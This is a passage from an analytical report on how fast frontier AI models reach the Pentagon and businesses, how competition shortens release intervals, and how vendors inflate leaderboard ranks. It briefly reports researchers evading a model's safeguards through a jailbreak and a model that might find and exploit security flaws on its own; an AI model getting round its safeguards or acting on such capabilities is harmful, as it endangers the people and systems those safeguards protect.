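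Military users have also complained about problems that a newer model would not fix. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features: GenAI.mil had no API access, could not work inside an email inbox, and did not let the official build agents.

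### The case for more testing

War on the Rocks, a national security publication, has criticised the idea of shortening evaluation to meet the 30-day deadline. Its article cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Operators could trust a model too much if its recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates. Such error rates could also be a reason to replace old models quickly if newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the department would have to test the new model to know whether it does.

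Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related objection to earlier Pentagon contracts with four AI developers. She said testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescales of those contracts, and noted that the department had halved the office that oversees operational testing. A shorter deadline would be harder to meet with fewer testers.

The memorandum sets the same 30-day deadline for GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, although the stakes differ. GenAI.mil handles unclassified tasks such as planning documents and travel forms, and officials say they don't want to use its models for combat. A month of testing may be enough for travel forms. It is much harder to defend for Maven, Palantir's platform for command and control and intelligence, which also uses frontier models. A deadline that varied with the stakes would answer most of the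 objection to short testing while keeping routine upgrades fast.

The department could also start its tests earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should work closely with vendors to understand how they test their models. Another article in War on the Rocks suggests placing military liaisons inside AI companies and delaying the public release of breakthrough models, so that the armed forces get them first. The proposal is meant to preserve an American lead over China, but it would also allow more time for testing.

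### Whether models have arrived on time

The department's record since January is mixed and varies greatly by vendor. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil's users in April, about eight weeks after Google's commercial customers got it. That is nearly twice the limit, though military users had already spent several weeks with a preview version, which might count as deployment. The pace had apparently improved by August, when an unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The account is hard to check without the name of the model or the network.

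OpenAI's first deployment took much longer. The company announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February. In June it expected to launch in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The service opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the newer family, 53 days before the launch, so the portal's newest tool opened with an older model than the public could already use.

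Other parts of the government could already use GPT-5.6 models. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that they were available by 4 August, at most 26 days after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise with federal security authorisation. This suggests that the Pentagon's delay came from its separate environment and checks rather than from OpenAI being unready to sell.

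Progress on classified networks is harder to measure. Eight companies signed agreements in May to deploy frontier AI there (DefenseScoop, 2026), but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would arrive. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that month that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" (Defense One, 2026).

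The dispute with Anthropic showed that the department would put other conditions ahead of having the newest models. The memorandum also demands contracts that permit "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began removing its models. A district judge ruled against the department in August, but a second case was still pending in September, when Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other vendors. The department gave up the developer whose model topped Epoch AI's index at the end of July. Michael said the department uses several vendors because the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". Using several vendors also reduces the pressure on each one to deliver on time, because staff can use a rival's model while they wait.

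Later guidance still emphasizes speed but adds conditions. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to update their purchasing processes. It sets no 30-day limit. It requires standard methods for testing AI systems and bars vendors from materially changing a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor therefore could not replace the model inside a mission system on release day unless the government had approved the change. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush was putting Americans at risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

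A shortage of computing power may also weaken the preference for the newest model. In September, Cameron Stanley, who leads the office responsible for the 30-day schedule, said the department needed models that were "fit for purpose" and the right size, to reduce the cost of running them. Ramp's business customers do something similar when they make a cheaper model the default.

It is not publicly clear whether any signed contract includes the 30-day criterion. The memorandum requires monthly reports on deployment speed for its main projects, but they go to senior officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found in November that Stanley's office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, had also removed details of its structure and priorities from its website.

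## How competition for first place shortens release intervals

Competition for first place in the rankings is probably one reason a developer releases a model on a particular day, a choice the Pentagon's rule does not explain. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, while recent leaders have typically held it for weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic release new models roughly three or four times as often as they did in 2024. Faster technical progress would explain part of this even without competition, and in 2026 safety concerns and a government order held back several models despite the pressure to compete.

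### Shorter leads and more frequent releases

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led the index between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI found that they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counts every change in the leading model, even when both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days without a break. In 2025 OpenAI led for at least another 161 days, from o3-pro in June until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A company has less reason to hurry its next release when it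 loses first place to its own newer model than when it loses it to a competitor.

Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In its June 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 never took first place, because it scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. In later figures, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points. Epoch AI says several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

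In the Substack essay *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) measured release intervals, the time between one company's successive major models, using 67 releases by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The table gives the average interval in days.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| All seven companies together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |

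The bottom row makes the pace look faster than it is at any one company. If seven companies each released a model every 56 days, evenly spread, the industry would release one every eight days. New companies shorten the industry's interval even if no company speeds up. Google's own interval grew in 2026.

Smaller releases also affect the figures for individual companies. Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to companies releasing improvements in small steps instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. The result also depends on what counts as a major model. OpenAI's main numbered models, from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, came out an average of 53 days apart, not 35. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, one point behind Claude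 Opus 4.6. Still, differences in counting probably don't explain all of a three- or fourfold change in two years.

A delay looks worse to a developer when its lead will be short. Suppose a developer has a model ready that would take first place, and its rivals' release dates are fixed. Two more weeks of testing would use up 4% of a lead that would otherwise last a year, but 29% of one that would last seven weeks.

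However, the developer loses 14 days in both cases. If leading earned a constant amount each day, the financial loss would also be the same. Shorter leads make delay more expensive when launching in first place brings a separate reward, for instance because buyers with new projects try whichever model has just taken the lead. If a new leader appears about every seven weeks, there is roughly a one in 49 chance each day that a rival will launch first. With a hypothetical reward of $245 million, a day's delay would cost about $5 million on average, compared with $0.7 million when leads lasted a year.

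### How long a company should test

A simple model shows how the cost of delay could affect testing. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose an AI system has some serious faults, such as ways round its safeguards, and testing for t days finds this share of them:

1 − exp(−kt)

Software engineers use the same curve to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The constant k sets how quickly testing finds them. If 1/k is 60 days, testing finds 63% of the bugs in the first 60 days and another 23% in the next 60, because fewer are left to find.

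Each day of delay costs the company c. If it released the system without testing, the faults would cost it H in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. Testing for t days reduces that to H exp(−kt), so the company's total cost is:

ct + H exp(−kt)

One more day of testing costs c and saves kH exp(−kt). The company should stop testing when the two are equal, which gives:

t = (1/k) ln(kH/c)

With 1/k at 60 days and H at $600 million, the company's best choice depends on c as follows:

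| Cost of a day's delay | Best testing time | Faults found | Expected cost of remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 138 days | 90% | $60 million |
| $2 million | 97 days | 80% | $120 million |
| $5 million | 42 days | 50% | $300 million |
| $10 million | 0 days | 0% | $600 million |

Each time c doubles, the best testing time falls by about 42 days, until the company does best to release at once.

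These daily costs are modest for the largest developers. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, or roughly $178 million and $110 million a day. A delay cost of $5 million a day would equal about 3% of Anthropic's daily revenue and 5% of OpenAI's. In the model, growth alone does not shorten testing. If a company doubles in size and has twice as much to lose from both delays and faults, its best testing time stays the same.

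Buyers who reward newness raise c, the profit a vendor loses for each day it waits to release. Suppose the new AI projects that businesses award each day are worth $10 million in profit to vendors. If a tenth of that profit goes to whichever vendor has the newest model, a vendor that could release the newest model loses $1 million for each day it waits, and should test for 138 days. If half does, the vendor loses $5 million a day and should test for 42 days. Nobody has measured this fraction for real buyers. It may be small, since most upgrades are to a newer model from the same vendor and existing customers can usually wait.

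The company also leaves some of the harm out of H. If criminals use an undetected fault to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. If such outsiders would suffer another $600 million of harm, counting it would raise the best testing time at $5 million a day from 42 days to 83.

The company's c can also be higher than society's loss from a delay, since a sale that goes to a rival is not a loss to society as a whole. If society loses only $1 million of the $5 million, because customers wait for a better product, the best testing time for society is 180 days.

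A short schedule does not always mean poor testing. If the company finds faults twice as fast, perhaps by hiring more testers, its best testing time at $5 million a day is still 42 days, but it finds 75% of the faults instead of 50%. The model also assumes that testing starts only when the system is otherwise ready for release, but developers can test unfinished versions. The model's least realistic assumption may be that the company can put a price on faults it has not found yet.

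### Patching, racing and cooperating

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), the economists Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang explain why a software company might release a product with more bugs and fix it later. A patch costs about the same to write whether the program has a thousand users or a million, so this strategy suits a company with a large market. In the testing model, patching lowers H. If it halved H to $300 million, a company losing $5 million a day should not wait at all.

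AI developers can quickly patch a model on their own servers for every customer at once, but they can't patch copies of open-weight models that users have already downloaded. A patch also can't undo an earlier break-in. Still, early release can benefit the public. In the economists' model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build a transformative AI whose faults could be too serious to patch. Each of several teams decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and disaster is more likely the less careful that team has been. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. Surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities can raise it too, because a team that knows a rival is close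 behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions.

Public leaderboards provide this kind of information, and the scores at the top are very close. Under the model, publishing rankings could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though they help buyers. But the race in the model happens once and has a single winner, whereas AI companies compete repeatedly and several earn money at the same time. Losing one round therefore matters less, and the incentive to gamble should be weaker.

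In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield consider how companies could avoid such a race. Every company might prefer that all of them test for longer, but none wants to be the only one that does. The researchers argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, share both the benefits of cooperating and the harm from failing to, gain little by breaking an agreement, and lose little when another company breaks it.

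An agreement of this kind would lower c. If every developer waits an extra 14 days, their order in the rankings stays the same, and each loses only the income it would have earned from having a better product sooner.

### Whether OpenAI hurried GPT-5.2

Competition appears to have hastened the release of GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to concentrate staff and computing power on ChatGPT. The company also delayed its advertising plans, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and 28 days after GPT-5.1.

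OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but brought it forward under pressure from competitors, according to a report from The Verge that techyes reposted. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve it. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts that article, which also quotes Altman's memo. Altman wanted OpenAI to make better use of user feedback and gave an example of the goal: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

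OpenAI denied that Gemini 3 had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Business customers, including the legal software company Harvey, had been testing it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red. Executives also said OpenAI was developing several releases at once (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

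These accounts are mostly compatible, since a company can spend months building a model and still bring its launch forward, especially if it has several in progress. They differ only on why OpenAI chose that week. The Verge and the Journal relied on unnamed sources, but their reports appeared before the launch and support each other. OpenAI, meanwhile, had an obvious reason to deny that it had rushed. It probably did move the date, though by no more than 20 days, since the original plan was also for December.

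The case is weaker evidence about safety testing and procurement. The employees wanted time to improve the model, which may or may not have included making it safer. Altman's memo was about ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users, most of whom had never been involved in a tender. But executives also hoped GPT-5.2 would give the company momentum with programmers and business customers, so business buyers were part of the reason they wanted a strong release.

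OpenAI may have hurried to release GPT-5.2 to regain first place, but its lead over Google was small at best. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4, while the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7. OpenAI's and Google's models tied at 73 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

### Other reasons to release sooner

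Investors may have put as much pressure on OpenAI as customers did. It had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centres and chips, and according to the Journal article in Low's post, it might be unable to pay for them if competitors kept taking its market share. Anthropic faced similar pressures in February 2025, according to a magazine profile copied on Readwise. Days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was rushing to keep up with competitors while raising money at a valuation of more than $60 billion. Investor pressure is hard to separate from customer pressure, because an investor who sees a company fall behind may expect its customers to leave.

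Cheap open-weight rivals take longer to catch up. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro about six and a half months after GPT-5 Pro's release. A two-week delay would use up only 7% of that period. Open-weight competition therefore gives developers a reason to keep improving their models and to cut prices, but it doesn't explain why anyone would rush out a flagship model two weeks early.

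Developers also learn from users, which gives them another reason to release early. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and used their choices in training. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can collect such comparisons through its existing product, so it needs a new release less than a company with few customers does.

Faster technical progress could explain much of the shortening in release intervals, even without competition for first place. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the best scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. At that rate, a company that released a new model after every fixed amount of progress would release two to three times as often. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's release interval shortened by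 a factor of 2.9 and Anthropic's by a factor of four.

This comparison is rough because reasoning models first appeared during 2024, so that year's intervals already include some of the effect. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three of its four measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not on the fourth. Competition could also have caused some of the faster progress by prompting companies to spend more on research.

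AI that helps with research should shorten release intervals further, but it is unclear how much it already has, because Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and the training methods that arrived with them. Segreto treats research automation as a possible cause of the next halving. He also argues that competition will keep up the pressure, because any developer that slows down would lose its API revenue to rivals "within a quarter". He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with Menlo's finding that only 11% of companies switched vendors in a year.

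### What delayed models in 2026

The race for first place was close throughout 2026, but developers still held back several models. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, and the company limited the full version to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic gave up sales that a company concerned only with speed would have made.

In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees. Keegan reported, in a later item on the same page as *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, that Anthropic responded by turning off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic said in a statement that officials had described a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's restrictions, and it played down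 the danger. The Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed discussions between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic whose researchers had evaded some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The order showed developers that one fault in a model's safeguards could cost them all of its sales. In the testing model, this raises H and justifies longer testing. The suspension may also have depressed the first-month sales of Fable 5 that Ramp recorded. If so, those figures understate what businesses would pay for the top model.

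In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and put off its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The company was concerned that the model might be able to find unknown security flaws and build attacks on them by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra models were on sale by October, when Kharazian counted them among the top lines, so the delay lasted less than three months.

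Companies may have had other motives for these pauses. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that developers could have been short of computing power, trying to control spending before going public, or hoping for rules that would keep out new competitors. He also describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, which would make the release date partly a government decision.

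Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident or order had forced it. The company put off pretraining its next model, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

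Six weeks is most of a typical lead on Epoch AI's index and longer than Anthropic's average release interval in early 2026. But a delay to pretraining may not delay the release by as much, since the company could save time in later stages. The delay also doesn't lengthen testing for models that have already finished training.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that calls for a slower pace across the industry and follows another from September, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" but argues that it can also raise standards. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says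 those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. If so, buyers could reward careful testing as well as newness. However, his detailed example is about recruitment, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence.

In the essay, Amodei also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their own successors and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. A legal requirement that covers every developer solves the problem Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described, because a company no longer loses its place to a competitor that spends less time on testing.

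Regulators would need a way to measure the pace. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so it falls as models improve. It would show how much a developer's models had improved even if all its rivals' models had improved equally, which a leaderboard rank would not.

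Critics think these proposals allow too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, and that the United States could not do this alone without losing its lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

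## How vendors raise a leaderboard rank without improving the product equally

A developer can raise its leaderboard rank without improving its product equally. It can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, train on tasks that resemble the test, or enter a version that customers can't buy. Private testing probably adds at most tens of points on Arena, which is enough to reorder the leaders but not to lift a weak model to the top. Benchmark scores still follow broad progress in AI, but in November 2026, two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's index performed quite differently when researchers gave them real work.

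### What a rating gap means

Under the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

When two models have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 10 points raises the leader's chance to 51%, 50 points to 57%, 100 points to 64% and 400 points to 91%. At a gap of 100 points, voters still prefer the lower-rated model's answer more than a third of the time.

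Arena's software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Because the method assumes that one number describes each model, it can rank two models that no visitor has compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of the time. The assumption fails when A writes better code and C writes better Russian, since the result then depends on what visitors ask.

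A vote also records which answer won but not by how much, so a model that is slightly friendlier in every answer can earn the same rating as one that avoids a serious mistake in some answers.

Every rating also has a margin of error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points if opponents are evenly matched. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires for a rank, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

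### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of the same model under ten code names, and each receives 3,000 votes. Luck alone spreads their scores around the true rating with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will probably be above the true rating, because it belongs to the luckiest copy. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10 points here.

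Developers usually enter versions trained on slightly different data or with different settings, so choosing the best one raises the score by more than it would if the versions were identical. This table shows the average gain over a typical version, first for identical versions and then for versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure that Singh and colleagues also use.

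| Versions tested | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if versions are identical | Gain if true ratings vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 points | 39 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

Most of the gain in the last column comes from picking a version that voters prefer. With ten versions, this accounts for about 29 of the 32 points, and luck accounts for the other three. Collecting new votes after the release would remove only those three points. It matters more to a buyer whether voters want the same things the buyer wants, and whether the version on the leaderboard is the one on sale.

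### Meta's 27 variants

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private variants out of its public data, so the researchers also ran 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard.

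Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its vendor. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify 14 other models. But dozens of variants identified themselves as Meta's Llama, often repeatedly, so the count for Meta is unlikely to be far wrong.

Meta ran these tests shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, which puzzled users who found it no better than models ranked below it. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. If so, the rating could have been accurate for the version tested but of little use to buyers judging the product.

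Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from testing its variants. They estimated the gain with a simulation, which they report as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box but about 50 points for 20 in the main text and an appendix. Testing more variants can't reduce the gain, so both figures can't be right for the same simulation. The lower one is safer, since the appendix explains it in detail. It would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the higher figure would require about 65.

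The researchers also tried the method on Arena itself, using models from the AI company Cohere. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points on either side, so the score ranges overlap within each pair. Chance alone produced the 17-point gap between the identical copies, and it was enough to place four other models between them.

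Private testing could also make the leader change more often. A Gemini model from Google took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with another version the next day. Singh and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it has been testing several variants at once. Some leads on Arena may therefore be short because developers are choosing among finished versions rather than because research is faster.

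### Learning from the voters' questions

Developers also gain from seeing what Arena's visitors ask. When a model on Arena runs through its developer's own API, the developer receives every question sent to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the only model from Reka, a start-up.

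Last month's leaderboard questions help vendors prepare for next month's because some questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, and had an AI model judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

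| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. This is good evidence that training on benchmark-like tasks can raise a related score without improving the model generally. It is weaker evidence that the training was useless to customers, because a model can become more helpful in conversation without learning more facts. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may come from style.

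Removing old models can distort the ratings too. Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models by spring 2025, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' questions had also changed, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on the old mix of questions. In Singh and colleagues' simulation with four models, retiring one while the questions were changing altered the order of the rest. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones, so the open models' ratings were somewhat more likely to be out of date.

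Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the research after its own model seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this. The other five worked at universities and a non-profit institute. Because of Cohere's interest, the study's figures are worth checking against Arena's reply.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena denied favouring large developers. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its system had capacity for, and that large labs test more because they build more. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that Cohere had never tested a private variant before their study, and that they learned of the practice only while discussing something else with Arena. Both accounts can be true,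 since smaller developers may not have known they could ask.

The other large disagreement was over the size of the advantage. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much variants would differ. By Arena's own analysis, a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that gain would disappear as new votes arrived. This is close to the 14 points in the first table for 50 identical versions, so Arena seems to be counting only the gain from luck.

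Arena regards any further gain as a real improvement. According to The Decoder, its operators called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for a chatbot aimed at the general public, but a company that needs a model to process invoices correctly has less reason to care whether Arena's visitors liked its tone.

Arena's objection to the training experiment was sound, because the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of live votes. Arena also objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about definitions, since in the study's own figures fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and all open models for 38.6%.

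Since then, Arena has fixed some of the problems. Under the rules it updated in April 2026, a model that its developer tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. That should remove most of the luck. A developer that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses what Meta appears to have done with Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

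Developers can still test several variants and keep the results of the rejected ones private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena also continues to give developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models.

### Who pays for the rankings

Arena began as a university research project. In September 2025, it started selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs it ranks. The service was earning $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations.

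Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, also owns part of OpenAI.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their own ratings. There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a model's rank for a customer, but the conflict could more plausibly affect its rules. Arena charges customers by usage, which ties its growth to how actively labs test and release models, according to the research firm Sacra. A strict limit on private variants could therefore cost Arena revenue.

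Other ranking services also sell to frontier labs. Sacra estimates that Design Arena was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from labs that pay for private evaluations, user preference data and launch-day benchmarking.

### Test questions in the training data

The questions in a fixed benchmark can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Live votes mostly avoid this problem. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people publish and discuss benchmark questions and answers.

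SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, is an example. It gives a model real problems to fix in open-source software, then runs the software's own tests on the result. The problems and their solutions are public. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

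OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. Such flaws increase the advantage from contamination, because a model that has memorised the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. The benchmark has 500 problems, so if those 82 were impossible to pass fairly, a model that had not memorised solutions could score at most about 84%. Leading models were already scoring about 80%, so a further gain of several points may have come from better programming ability or just from memorised answers.

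Contamination is hard to prove from outside. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it. This is difficult to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. But a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works reliably across different kinds of contamination and levels of access to the model. A buyer therefore usually can't tell how much of a score comes from memory.

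This evidence shows that some scores are too high, which is compatible with models becoming much more capable. Landgrebe and Smith use it to argue that benchmarks reveal little about machine intelligence, and they also believe that human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines. The evidence falls far short of supporting these claims.

### Choosing the test and the settings

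A vendor can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. SWE-bench Pro includes private code that its creators bought from companies, which makes contamination less likely. When it came out, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the newer test is deliberately harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. Still, a buyer who saw only the SWE-bench Verified score would think the model was much better at fixing software than a buyer who saw only the SWE-bench Pro score.

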